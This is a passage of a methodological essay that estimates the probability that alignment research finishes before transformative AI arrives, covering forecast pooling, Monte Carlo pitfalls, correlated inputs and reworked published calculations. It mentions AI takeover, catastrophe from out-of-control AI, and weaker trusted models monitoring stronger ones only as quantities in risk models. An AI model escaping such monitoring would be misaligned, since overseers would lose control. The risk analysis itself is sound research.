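The lognormal matches his first two points exactly but reaches 90% in about 2040, 30 years earlier than his forecast. This halves P compared with the calendar-year version. The other two distributions match everything he published but still give values of P ten percentage points apart, because he put 40% of his probability in a four-decade gap without specifying how it is spread. Someone using a forecast like this should ask for another point in the gap, such as the chance by 2040. The shape of the distribution after 2070 hardly matters, because in the base example the field has almost certainly finished by then.

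When a forecaster's 90% date is early, P depends most on where we put the last 10% of the probability. Kokotajlo's three dates in August were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030, the last of which is his 90% date. P is 3.5% if we put the remaining 10% just after April 2030, and 13% if we put it so late that enough alignment research is sure to be done first. We can't tell from the three dates which placement is closer to his view.

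### Removing dates that have passed

An older forecast puts some probability on dates that have since passed without transformative AI arriving. We remove that probability and rescale the rest, as we did for values of D below the work already done.

If we spread the first 10% of Lifland's probability evenly between August 2026 and June 2027, about 3.6% fell before December 2026. For the table above, we removed that 3.6% and divided the rest by 96.4%.

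This correction always moves a forecast later, because it uses only the fact that the event hasn't happened yet. Other evidence can easily outweigh it. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. METR's report then implied a speedup of about that size, and the forecasters moved their forecasts earlier.

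The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August the median was November 2027. It is therefore better to use a newer forecast than to take an old one and remove the dates that have passed. Anyone reporting P should give the date of the forecast behind it.

### The late tail

The 20-year date accounts for about 45% of P in the base example. The next table changes the weight on that date and keeps the other three weights in the same proportion to each other. The median of T is five years in every row.

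| Weight on the 20-year date | P |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 15% (base example) | 25% |
| 25% | 31% |

Two people can therefore agree that the median is five years and disagree by a factor of two about P. Their disagreement comes entirely from how they spread probability around the median, which headlines leave out.

The probability assigned to the late date affects P much more than the date itself. Moving the 20-year date to 30 years raises P only from 25% to 28%, and moving it to 100 years raises P to 29%. The field has a 75% chance of having finished by year 20, so a later date can add little. It is therefore more useful to debate whether the tail should get 5% or 25% of the probability than whether it ends in 2060 or 2090.

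### When more uncertainty helps

As the closed form showed, more uncertainty raises the probability of finishing in time if the field is behind and lowers it if the field is ahead. To find where the effect changes direction, we can start with a fixed time until transformative AI arrives, then replace it with equal chances of half that time and double that time.

| Central date | P if the date is certain | P with equal chances of half and double |
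|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 13% | 19% |
| 10 years | 33% | 44% |
| 20 years | 75% | 66% |

If the central date is 20 years away, doubling that to 40 years adds 25 percentage points to the probability, while halving it to 10 subtracts 42. The effect changes direction when the central date is between 16 and 17 years away.

Part of the gain at early dates comes from a later mean. Equal chances of 2.5 and ten years have a mean of 6.25 years, and a certain arrival at 6.25 years would give a P of 17.6%. So about four of the six extra percentage points come from the later mean, and the other two come from the spread, because the chance of finishing accelerates in the early years. If we hold the mean fixed, more spread raises P when all the dates fall before year 12.6 and lowers it when they all fall after.

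When D is log-uniform from 10,000 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, P depends only on the mean of T, as long as cumulative effort stays within those bounds. For example, P is 40% whether transformative AI is certain to arrive in ten years or equally likely to arrive in one year or 19 years.

The mean is no longer enough to calculate P once some of the dates fall beyond year 25.3, when the field reaches the upper bound. Suppose transformative AI has a seven in eight chance of arriving in five years and otherwise takes 45. The mean is still ten years, but P is only 30%, because almost 20 of the 45 years come after the work is done and add nothing to P. The mean alone is therefore enough for a forecast like Kokotajlo's, but not for one like Lifland's, which gives a 90% chance of arrival by 2070.

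### If transformative AI never arrives

Some forecasters give a probability n that transformative AI never arrives. If alignment has a solution and people keep working on it, the field eventually finishes in all of those cases, so

P = n + (1 − n) × P(if it arrives)

Adding a 10% chance that transformative AI never arrives raises P in the base example from 25% to 32%. The increase is misleading because nobody needs the solution in the extra cases. For most purposes, the probability assuming transformative AI does arrive is more useful, and it is still 25%. People should say which of the two they are reporting.

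In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the experts' median answers give a 20% chance of no AGI before 2100. If we draw straight lines between the median answers and treat that 20% as a chance that the field finishes first, P is 77%. If we leave the 20% out, P is 71%. Both are lower than the 86% we got by treating 2050 as certain, because uncertainty about the arrival date lowers P when the date is that late.

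### Pooling forecasters who disagree

Someone who doesn't know which forecaster to believe can calculate P for each one and take a weighted average:

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …

where the weights add up to one. This follows directly from the formula, which is itself an average over arrival dates. Averaging the values of P gives the same answer as averaging the forecasters' probabilities for each date and doing the calculation once, provided that the choice of forecaster tells us nothing about D.

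Averaging the dates gives a different answer from averaging the probabilities. In August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. The midpoint is December 2028, two years from now, and treating that date as certain gives a 4.5% probability that enough alignment research is done in time. Calculated separately, the probability is about 6% for Kokotajlo (if the last tenth of his probability falls ten years from now) and 32% for Lifland (using his middle version), which average 19%. Most of that 19% comes from Lifland's long tail, which the average of the medians leaves out.

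Averaging dates is even worse in a large survey, because there is no limit on how late an answer can be. When the 2023 survey asked for the year with a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, the median answer was 70 years away and the mean was 784,000 years away.

Adamczewski considers two other ways to pool forecasts. The first takes the median forecaster's probability at each date. He uses it for his own summary, but has very low confidence that it improves on the mean. It produces a more concentrated distribution, so it tends to remove the tails that P depends on. The second takes the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme views much more influence. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 10%, the mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the first forecaster changes to 0.1%, the mean only falls to 5.05%, but the geometric method falls to 1.0%. Adamczewski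 advises using the geometric method only if we can take extreme forecasts at face value.

The method of averaging matters when forecasters disagree as much as they do now. Arrival in one year gives a 2% probability that enough alignment research is done in time, and the expert survey gives 77%. With equal weights, the ordinary average of these probabilities is 39%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 21%. The ordinary average is the right one for someone who thinks one of the two forecasts is roughly correct but cannot tell which.

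However, equal weights are hard to justify. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies overestimated it only slightly. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

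The Forecasting Research Institute's survey had a similar problem while it was still running. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours. The experts also answered months before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed.

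This is a reason to give the late forecast less weight, but not to ignore it. Most of the errors concerned benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. The survey's definition of AGI depends on AI performing well across every non-physical occupation.

| Weight on the expert survey (the rest on arrival in one year) | P |
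|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 21% |
| 50% | 39% |

Moving ten percentage points of weight to the later forecast adds about seven points to P. We should adjust both forecasts to the same milestone before choosing the weights, because some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the difference between automating AI research and outperforming professionals in every desk job.

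## Running the calculation as a simulation and finding its errors

The table for the base example has four rows because T has four possible values and the effort path is fixed. Suppose we are also unsure about the growth rate, the cap on headcount, the AI multiplier and the time needed to put a solution into practice. With five possible values for each, the table would have 2,500 rows. A Monte Carlo simulation avoids this by drawing a random value for each unknown, checking whether the field finishes in time, and repeating this thousands of times. The share of draws in which the field finishes in time is an estimate of P.

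### The algorithm

```
finished = 0
repeat n times:
    draw the growth rate and any other parameters of C(t)
    draw T
    draw D, and redraw it as long as D <= C(0)
    if D is finite and D <= C(T):
        finished = finished + 1
P = finished / n
```

In the base example, growth is always 20%, so the first line inside the loop does nothing. One draw might give a D of 90,000 and a T of ten years. Effort reaches only 61,917 researcher-years by then, so that draw doesn't count as a success. The next might give a D of 15,000 and a T of five years, which does count as a success because effort reaches 24,883.

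In a spreadsheet, LOGNORM.INV(0.1+0.9*RAND(), LN(100000), 1.797) draws D from the top 90% of its distribution, so there is no need to redraw.

The base example does not need a simulation. *The Problems with Monte Carlo Simulation* (2001), an article for financial planners, reports a columnist's view that a formula gives the same answer faster and slightly more accurately, so simulation is appropriate only when nobody can solve the formula. For P, that happens when there are more than two or three uncertain inputs, when those inputs depend on one another, or when we have to work out the effort path year by year. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* is an example of the last case. It divides the workforce that builds future AI into cooperative and uncooperative pools that each reproduce themselves, draws the uncertain rates at random, and plots the range of resulting trajectories.

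We can also mix the two methods. If D has a formula and the other inputs do not, we can draw only the other inputs and average the chance that D is below C(T) over those draws. In the base example, this cuts the random error by almost half.

### Sampling error

A simulation with n draws has a standard error of

√(P(1 − P)/n)

With 10,000 draws of the base example, the standard error is 0.43 percentage points. The exact answer is 24.7%, so about 95% of runs should give between 23.9% and 25.6%. A run that gives 27% almost certainly contains a mistake. The standard error is 1.4 points with 1,000 draws and 0.04 points with a million.

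Small differences between two runs are harder to measure. Raising annual growth from 20% to 21% raises P by 1.2 points, but the difference between two independent runs of 10,000 draws has a standard error of 0.6 points. If both runs use the same random numbers for D and T, their results differ only in the few draws where the extra growth changes the outcome, and the standard error falls to 0.1 points.

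The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) recommends using more draws than seem necessary, repeating the run with separate sequences of random numbers, and recording the random seed. For complex models it also recommends Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each distribution into slices and draws from every slice. Using this method for T alone would put exactly 3,000 of 10,000 draws at the two-year date, 3,000 at the five-year date and so on, and reduce the standard error to 0.36 points.

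More draws do not correct a biased calculation. Suppose the program calculates each year's research from the headcount on 1 January. This leaves out the work that people who join later do that year, so the 20-year total comes to about 350,000 researcher-years instead of 383,376, and P comes to 23.6%, which is off by more than one percentage point. Monthly steps would remove most of the error.

### When difficulty and arrival go together

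The algorithm above draws D and T separately, which assumes they are independent. To see how much this can matter, suppose D is either 20,000 or 500,000 researcher-years and T is either three or 15 years, with even odds for each. On the base path, effort reaches 17,280 researcher-years after three years and 154,070 after 15. The field therefore finishes in time only if the problem is easy and AI arrives late.

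If D and T are independent, that combination has a 25% chance. If hard problems always go with late arrival, the combination never happens and P is zero. If hard problems always go with early arrival, it happens half the time and P is 50%. The separate distributions of D and T are the same in all three cases, so checking each input on its own would not reveal the difference.

There are reasons to expect either pattern. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, suggests that today's approach to building AI may be unusually safe because models learn a great deal about human values from human text. AI that arrives soon will probably use this approach, so early arrival would coincide with an easier alignment problem. A common cause could also produce this pattern. For example, if small experiments reveal little about large systems, both AI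 capabilities and alignment will progress slowly.

In the other direction, the note argues that early arrival probably means a faster takeoff (a faster rise in capabilities once AI automates AI research). People would then have less opportunity to use weaker, trusted models to monitor and constrain stronger ones, so they might need a more complete solution, which would mean a higher D.

Forethought also expects more researchers and more knowledge if transformative AI arrives later. These are not reasons to correlate D with T, because C(t) already rises with time.

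A reader commenting on *three possibilities about AI alignment which are orthogonal to takeoff speed* disputed that the possibilities are independent of takeoff speed. Pessimism about alignment like Eliezer Yudkowsky's and the expectation of a fast takeoff both depend on a sudden jump in capability, the reader argued, so anyone who expects that jump should change both estimates, but the reader was unsure how strong the connection is.

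Nobody has data that would settle the sign of the dependence, let alone its size, but assuming independence is still not a neutral choice. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) list among the myths of risk analysis the idea that a lack of evidence about dependence justifies assuming there is none. The EPA advises trying a range of dependencies and reporting the results.

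Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, describe a convenient way to do this. It links the inputs through a copula, a function that joins separate distributions without changing any of them:

1. Draw two numbers from standard bell curves that have correlation r with each other. If z and e are independent draws, z and rz + √(1 − r²)e have this property.
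2. Convert each number to a percentile of the bell curve.
3. Use the first percentile to look up D and the second to look up T.

When r is positive, harder problems tend to go with later arrival. The table applies the method to the base example, using the distribution of D after conditioning.

| Dependence between D and T | P |
|---|---|
| Perfect, with the hardest problems at the latest dates | 4.5% |
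| r = 0.5 | 18% |
| Independent | 25% |
| r = −0.5 | 28% |
| Opposite, with the hardest problems at the earliest dates | 33% |

P falls as r rises because the field is behind in the central case. To finish in time, it usually needs the problem to be easier than expected, transformative AI to arrive later than expected, or both. A positive correlation makes it less likely that both happen.

In the closed form, a correlation of r changes the variance in the denominator from σ_D² + g²σ_T² to σ_D² + g²σ_T² − 2rgσ_Dσ_T. A positive r therefore makes the gap between the required effort and the effort at arrival less uncertain. Since the field is behind, this lowers P, from 33% to 28% when r is 0.5.

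To choose r, we can ask someone to imagine learning that D is at the 90th percentile of its distribution, and then to say at which percentile they would expect T. If they answer the 70th, the correlation between the percentiles is (70 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.5. The corresponding r is 0.52, so the conversion makes little difference. Clemen and Reilly also describe a question about two randomly chosen cases, such as whether the heavier of two men is also the taller. They consider it less useful for one-off events like global warming, and the arrival of transformative AI is also one.

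Weak correlations matter little here, since an r of 0.1 lowers P by about one percentage point. Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992), in *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, used normal and lognormal distributions with linear correlations to derive rules of thumb for when analysts can ignore correlations. Ferson and colleagues object that people have applied these rules too broadly. The rules work best for averages, while risk analysts usually care about the tails, where a dependence can have a large effect even if the correlation is zero.

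Even trying every value of r covers only a small part of the possible dependencies, as Ferson (1996) points out in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*. He multiplies two lognormal quantities and asks how often the product exceeds 14. If the quantities are independent, the answer is 6.5%, but if their dependence is unknown, it could be anywhere from zero to 25%.

In the base example, P can reach 48%, well above the 33% in the last row of the table. This happens if every problem that needs at most 61,917 researcher-years is paired with an arrival date just late enough for the field to solve it, and the 20-year date is always paired with a problem the field can solve in 10 to 20 years. No single correlation describes this pattern. It would be a strange coincidence without a cause, such as developers waiting for alignment research before building transformative AI. The lowest possible P is 4.5%,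 because the field solves the easiest problems even by the two-year date.

Describing the cause of a correlation is often clearer than assuming a figure such as 0.5, because people can argue with the description more easily. Suppose we think that AI arriving within five years would resemble today's systems and be easier to align, so we use a median D of 50,000 for the two early dates and 200,000 for the two late ones. P is then 23%. If we swap the medians, P is 27%.

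In this version, if D is below 10,000, we should redraw D and keep T, because the forecast of T already reflects what people know today, including that nobody has solved alignment. Discarding both would remove more of the early dates, which tend to be paired with easier problems, and would reduce the chance of arrival within five years from 60% to 56%.

The effort path can also depend on T. An investment boom might bring transformative AI sooner and bring more money for alignment. Suppose the field grows by 30% a year if AI arrives within five years and by 10% a year otherwise. Then P is 17%. If we instead draw the growth rate independently of T, with the same 60–40 odds, P is 26%, because many draws then combine fast growth with enough time to benefit from it.

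### Ignorance that the simulation averages away

Independent draws cause a similar problem within a single input. Suppose we know that cumulative effort will grow steadily, and we think rates of 10% and 30% a year are equally likely. The program should choose one rate at the start of each run and use it throughout. If it chooses again every year, almost every path mixes the two rates, and the high and low years cancel out.

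If total effort grows 10% a year for 20 years, it reaches about 67,000 researcher-years, and at 30% a year it reaches about 1.9 million. We originally thought these were the two possible outcomes. When the program redraws the growth rate every year, 88% of the paths end between 217,000 and 590,000, and almost none end near either original figure.

In the base example, the mistake barely changes P, which is 23% when we draw the rate once and 24% when we redraw it every year. The uncertainty in D hides the difference. When D is known, the effect can be much larger. If alignment needs exactly 100,000 researcher-years, AI arrives in exactly ten years, and growth is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, then the field finishes in time only at 30%, so P is 50%. When the program redraws the rate every year, the field needs at least nine years of 30% growth out of ten, which has a 1.1% chance.

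The same thing can happen when we divide D into parts. Suppose alignment has ten parts, and each needs 2,000 researcher-years if the field's current ideas are right or 20,000 if they are wrong. At even odds, the total is either 20,000 or 200,000, so the field has a 50% chance of finishing within five years. If the program samples separately for each part whether the ideas are right, the field finishes in time only if all ten parts need just 2,000 researcher-years, and the chance falls to 0.1%.

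Risk analysts describe this mistake as confusing uncertainty with variability. The EPA defines variability as real differences, such as those in people's body weights, that further study cannot reduce, and uncertainty as a lack of knowledge that study can sometimes reduce. The EPA's *Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments*, older guidance for one of the agency's regions, warns that the software of the time treated uncertainty as if it were variability. A program that redraws an unknown growth rate every year makes the same mistake.

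Real growth probably involves both a long-run average rate that we don't know and yearly deviations from it. We can draw the average once per path and then add a separate random deviation for each year. Plotting the paths makes the mistake easy to see, because a band that stays narrow for 20 years is inconsistent with having no idea how fast the field will grow.

Hoffman and Hammonds (1994), in *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Assessments*, distinguish between two kinds of question that need different simulations. A single set of draws from our beliefs is enough when the target is one fixed but unknown value, such as a particular person's exposure to a pollutant. Estimating the spread of exposures in a population, when that spread is itself uncertain, requires a two-dimensional simulation, with an outer loop for what we do not know and an inner loop for the differences between people.

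There is only one alignment field and one arrival of transformative AI, so calculating P takes only a single loop. A second loop helps show which unknown matters most. If we put the long-run growth rate in the outer loop, P is 11% when the rate is 10% and 36% when it is 30%. We would adopt one of these two probabilities if we learned the rate. Until then, P is their average, 23%, and the range from 11% to 36% is not a margin of error around it.

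Ferson would object to more than the loops, because he argues that risk analysis should use probabilities only for measured frequencies. He also rejects turning a bare range into a uniform distribution. He once asked members of an email list to multiply a number between 0.2 and 0.4 by a number between 0.3 and 0.5, with nothing else known. About two-thirds of the 55 who replied gave a range of 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third wanted to use probabilities, and most of those described a simulation with uniform distributions. Such a simulation makes central values more likely, although nothing in the question supports that.

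By Ferson's standard, someone who knows only that D is between 10,000 and 1,000,000 and that T is between two and 20 years could conclude almost nothing about P. But he also grants that a uniform distribution may be reasonable for a single unknown number, and that most theorists treat probability as a degree of belief. P is a degree of belief about a single event, so distributions based on judgement are legitimate inputs, though people should label them as judgements.

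### Counting the wrong thing

The last line of the loop counts the draws in which D is at most C(T). Averaging C(T)/D, the fraction of the work completed, instead gives a badly wrong estimate because a few very small values of D produce enormous fractions.

In the base example, before conditioning, today's fraction has a median of 10% and a mean of 50%. About 70% of that mean comes from the one-tenth of draws in which D is below 10,000 and the field would already have done more than all of the work. Conditioning removes those draws and lowers the mean to 17%, but as effort grows, fractions above 100% reappear and raise the mean again. By the time transformative AI arrives, the mean fraction is 143%, although P is only 25%.

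Capping each fraction at 100% gives an average of 44%. This is still not P, because the threshold model counts unfinished work as zero.

Some programs mistakenly keep the draws in which D is below the effort already spent. In the base example, this gives the unconditioned answer of 32%. Moving those values up to just above 10,000 still gives 32%, because the field then solves all of them almost immediately. Testing T near zero exposes both mistakes. When T is zero, P should be zero because the field has no time to finish, but the first program gives 10%. The second gives 10% as soon as T is slightly above zero.

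If C(0) is uncertain, the simulation has to compare D with the C(0) from the same draw. Dearnaley's highest estimate of past effort was 27,000 researcher-years. A program that sets C(0) to this figure but only checks that D exceeds 10,000 will count alignment as already solved in 15% of draws.

The program can also mishandle draws in which transformative AI never arrives. If these are 10% of draws, P should be 32%, as before. If the program replaces "never" with its last date, 20 years, P is 30%, because the field sometimes needs more than 20 years. If it deletes those draws, P is 25%, which is the probability given that transformative AI arrives and is wrong only if reported as the overall probability.

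Deleting the draws in which alignment is impossible is always a mistake. With a 20% chance of impossibility, P should be 20%, but deleting those draws returns it to 25%. Replacing an impossible D with a large number such as 1,000,000 is also unsafe, because the field reaches that figure in just over 25 years and would then appear to have solved an impossible problem.

Entering infinity is better in both cases, but the program must not count a success when both values are infinite. The algorithm therefore requires D to be finite. Most programming languages treat infinity as less than or equal to infinity, so without this requirement the program would count a success when alignment is impossible and transformative AI never arrives. With the two probabilities above, that would add two percentage points to P.

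### Tails from two percentiles

Many simulation packages let us enter two percentiles and choose a curve that passes through them. The curve then determines the probability of values beyond those points, whether or not anyone has considered how likely they are.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that transformative AI arrives within two years and a 50% chance that it arrives within five. A lognormal distribution through these points leaves a 15% chance that it takes more than 20 years. A Weibull distribution fits both points equally well but leaves only a 7% chance. With the D and C(t) of the base example, P is 29% for the lognormal and 24% for the Weibull, and the forecaster's two probabilities don't determine which distribution to use.

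Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995) found in *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment* that the choice of input distributions probably affects a simulated risk more than including correlations does. In the base example, the two effects are about equal. The curves differ by five percentage points, and a correlation of 0.5 between D and T changes P by six.

As with Lifland's forecast, we can fix this by asking for another point, in this case the 90% date. If nobody can give one, we should run the simulation with at least two curves and report each result.

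### Decimals

A simulation of the base example with ten million draws might give 24.73% for P. Its standard error would be about 0.014 percentage points, so usually only the last digit would change between runs. But the standard error measures only how accurately the computer has combined the inputs. Raising the median of D from 100,000 to 270,000, which is equally easy to defend, lowers P to 15%.

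PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, calls this mistake "hyper precision". In its list of common pitfalls, the agency also warns that modern software makes even a badly designed simulation look professional. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a far more detailed simulation of AI progress and acknowledges the same limitation. Only some of the simulation's parameters rest on data, and "the rest are intuitive guesses".

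The answer to the base example therefore shouldn't be stated more precisely than "about 25%", and 1,000 draws are enough to support that figure. Extra draws help with finding mistakes and comparing runs, but they don't justify adding digits to the answer.

### A checklist

The first tests below look for programming mistakes, since there is no point in exploring assumptions with a faulty program. The expected results are for the base example.

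1. Fix D at 100,000 and try single values of T. P should be 0% at 12 years and 100% at 13.
2. Restore the full distributions and run 10,000 draws. P should be between about 24% and 26%.
3. Set T to zero, then to one day. P should be zero, then almost zero. If it is near 10%, the program is counting problems that the field has already solved.
4. Set T to 100 years. P should be almost 100%, or one minus the probability that alignment is impossible.
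5. Print the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of every input and compare them with the intended values. For D after conditioning, the median should be about 125,000.
6. Plot 50 effort paths. If the growth rate is unknown, some paths should stay near the lowest rate and others near the highest for all 20 years.
7. Count the draws in which AI never arrives or alignment is impossible, and check how the program scores each combination.
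8. Halve the time step. If P moves by more than the sampling error, halve it again.
9. Repeat the run with a different seed, and record both seeds.
10. Link D and T with correlations of −0.5 and 0.5. P should be about 28% and 18%.
11. Replace the curves for D and T with others that match the same known percentiles, and record how far P moves.
12. Report P to the nearest few percentage points, together with the range from the previous two tests.

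## Three published calculations reworked

Few people have published a calculation of this kind. The three below date from 2022 to 2026, and some of their inputs are more outdated than others, so we treat them as examples of method, not as current estimates. Apart Research entered a solution date directly, Alex Bates simulated a race against catastrophe, and Roger Dearnaley measured how much of the work is done.

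### A guess at the solution date

In the summer of 2022, 14 people met in London to discuss the future of AI safety and drew their forecasts for AGI on a whiteboard. They then tried to forecast when alignment would be solved. Very few had ever thought about it, and the few who offered a date ended up at 2037, 15 years away.

Apart Research's *Safety timelines* (2022) turned that date into a probability. Apart, an AI safety research group, gave the solution date a bell curve centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of 10 years. It then compared dates drawn from this curve with dates drawn from a forecast for "weak" AGI on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The solution came first in 58.73% of the draws. This calculation uses the race form of our formula, with the solution date S entered directly.

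The centre of the curve is weak evidence because it leaves out everyone at the meeting who had no date to offer. Some of them may have thought alignment would take far longer, or that nobody could say how long it would take. According to a footnote, Apart chose the width of the curve for illustration. One reader suggested basing the date on how long comparable research projects had taken, using old grants from public funders such as DARPA, the US defence research agency. Apart replied that its next report would do something similar, including a look at how long mathematical problems had stayed open.

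The curve also gives about a 7% chance that people had solved alignment before 2022. Removing that probability and rescaling the rest lowers the answer to (58.73 − 6.68)/(100 − 6.68), or 56%.

A larger problem is that the published figure is hard to reproduce. Hadshar, who wrote up a forecasting tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the Metaculus median for weak AGI was 2028 on 31 October 2022. With that median, the answer can hardly reach 58.73%. Half of the draws have AI arriving by 2028, and Apart's curve gives alignment at most an 18% chance of being finished by then, so those draws contribute at most nine percentage points. The other half contribute at most 50, so the total is at most 59%. To get that close to 59%, nearly all the draws in the first half would have to fall right around 2028, and nearly all the others so late that alignment was almost sure to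 be finished.

Metaculus also had a forecast for a stronger form of AGI, with a median of 2040. A bell curve centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of nine years gives 59%, so Apart may have used that forecast by mistake. Or it may have used an older version of the weak forecast, since one team in the tournament noted that the weak forecast's median had moved six years earlier during 2022.

| Deadline | Chance that alignment comes first | After removing solution dates before 2022 |
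|---|---|---|
| As published | 59% | 56% |
| 2028 exactly (median for weak AGI) | 18% | 13% |
| 2040 exactly (median for strong AGI) | 62% | 59% |

The choice of milestone therefore matters far more than the dates that had already passed. Weak AGI was a poor choice in any case, because a system could meet all its criteria without being capable of a takeover. A single system had to pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, do well on a test of common sense and on school mathematics, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

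Another reader questioned drawing the two dates independently, since AI might help with alignment research and progress in alignment often makes AI more capable, so the dates could move together. Apart agreed that such effects were likely and said it had meant only to show that people could do the calculation once they had modelled these effects. With the 2040 bell curve, where alignment is ahead in the central case, a correlation of 0.5 between the dates raises the probability from 59% to 62%. With a 2028 median, the same correlation would lower the probability, as in the base example.

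Apart's curve isn't expressed in researcher-years, but we can convert it to the terms of the base example. In that example, effort reaches about 63,000 researcher-years at the start of 2037, and ten years of 20% growth equal 1.82 on the natural log scale. The curve is therefore equivalent to a lognormal D with a median of 63,000 researcher-years and a log standard deviation of 1.82, almost the same width as in the base example. If we condition this distribution on alignment being unsolved today and combine it with the base example's four arrival dates, P is 29%.

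Estimates of when AGI will arrive have moved much more than estimates of when alignment will be solved. In 2026, Metaculus' median forecasts were September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for the stronger form. If we keep Apart's curve, remove the dates before December 2026 and treat each median as certain, the chance that alignment comes first is 2% for weak AGI and 13% for the stronger form. The 2% is close to the result of asking forecasters directly: in Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*, 211 forecasters gave a 1% chance that people would solve the control problem before weak AGI.

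Apart went on to use its solution curve to adjust estimates of the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. It averaged the estimates of 24 people, which came to 28.73%, and assumed that a solution would work 90% of the time. It then reduced the average by the chance that a working solution existed in each year. Applied to the overall result of 58.73%, this gives

28.73% × (1 − 0.5873 × 0.9) = 13.5%

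This probably counts alignment research twice. Apart concedes in another footnote that many such estimates already assume that people are working on safety. If the 24 people had allowed for the same chance of a working solution, their estimate of the risk without any solution would be about 61%, and 28.73% would already be the final answer. The average also mixed estimates that answered different questions. Apart corrected its list after one researcher pointed out that a 30% figure on it was for a very specific scenario involving one training method, and that the number for the broader question might be more like 10%.

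### A race against catastrophe

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates used a survey of people interested in the subject to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates entered a companion essay in Open Philanthropy's AI worldview contest, using a simulation that incorporated Apart's idea that alignment might come first.

Bates started with a model by Joseph Carlsmith, which treats catastrophe as a series of six steps. Multiplying the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, gives the total risk. Bates compares this to watching one runner in a hurdles race and asking only whether the runner finishes. Another runner might finish first, so Bates added two competitors. One was the solution to alignment, and the other was any unrelated disaster, such as a pandemic or a permanent totalitarian government.

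The inputs came from Bates's 2022 survey. Respondents gave a probability for each step, along with dates for the invention of AI, for catastrophe and for the solution to alignment. The median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and the median for alignment was 2060. Taken alone, the medians suggest that alignment would be solved three to six years too late.

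The simulation fixed the probability of each step at the survey average, assumed that AI would be invented before 2070, and drew the dates at random from the survey answers. It recorded which event came first in each of thousands of runs. Including competing events reduced the share of runs in which out-of-control AI caused a catastrophe by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

We can estimate something like P from these numbers. Since 6.7 is 68% of 9.8, something else came first in about 32% of the runs that would otherwise have ended in this kind of catastrophe. Alignment's share must be lower than 32%, because Bates acknowledges that quite a lot of the probability went to other bad outcomes. The essay's bar for good AI outcomes doesn't help here, because it counts alignment only when it prevents a catastrophe.

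Even then, the result would be the chance that alignment comes before a catastrophe, which is a much easier deadline to meet than the arrival of AI. Only one respondent expected alignment before AI was invented, while about 20% expected it before a catastrophe. If the danger in the base example came five years after each arrival date and research continued at the same pace, P would rise from 25% to 43%. Someone who expects several safe years after AI arrives could reasonably use the later deadline, but they would also have to assume that developers could fix systems already in use.

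**Separating answers that belong together.** Each respondent's dates presumably made sense together. Someone who thinks everything in AI will happen slowly may give late dates for both catastrophe and alignment. Drawing each date separately can combine one person's late date for catastrophe with another person's early date for alignment.

Suppose there are three respondents:

| Respondent | Catastrophe | Solution to alignment |
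|---|---|---|
| A | 2035 | 2040 |
| B | 2055 | 2060 |
| C | 2080 | 2085 |

All three respondents expect alignment to be five years too late. If we draw one respondent at a time and use both of their dates, alignment never comes first. If we draw the dates separately, there are nine equally likely combinations, and alignment comes first in three of them. The simulation then gives a 33% chance to an outcome that no respondent expected. If all three had expected alignment to be five years early instead, separate draws would lower the chance that alignment comes first from 100% to 67%.

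Keeping each person's answers together is better, but a single date still leaves out that person's own uncertainty. If we keep the answers together and add an independent bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years around every date in the table, alignment comes first in 36% of draws. The separate draws gave a similar figure only because disagreement between people happened to stand in for each person's own uncertainty. If everyone in the group had agreed on every date, separate draws would have shown no uncertainty.

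We can make a rough correction for the real survey. If alignment comes first for about 20% of respondents, and everyone otherwise has the same 9.8% risk, the risk falls to 7.8% instead of 6.7%. Part of the gap comes from unrelated disasters, which this correction leaves out.

**Blank answers.** Some people gave no date for alignment. Bates assumed they thought it was impossible, because some of their comments suggested this. Whenever the simulation drew one of these answers, it treated alignment as impossible. But a blank can also mean "I don't know", and Bates says a new survey should ask about this explicitly.

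Among respondents who thought people could solve alignment within a century, 65% expected a solution before a catastrophe. Using only those respondents would lower the risk from 7.8%, the figure for everyone, to 9.8% × 0.35, or 3.4%. Neither figure is quite right, because the lower one excludes people who gave very late dates as well as those who gave none, and the higher one assumes that every blank is a firm prediction of failure.

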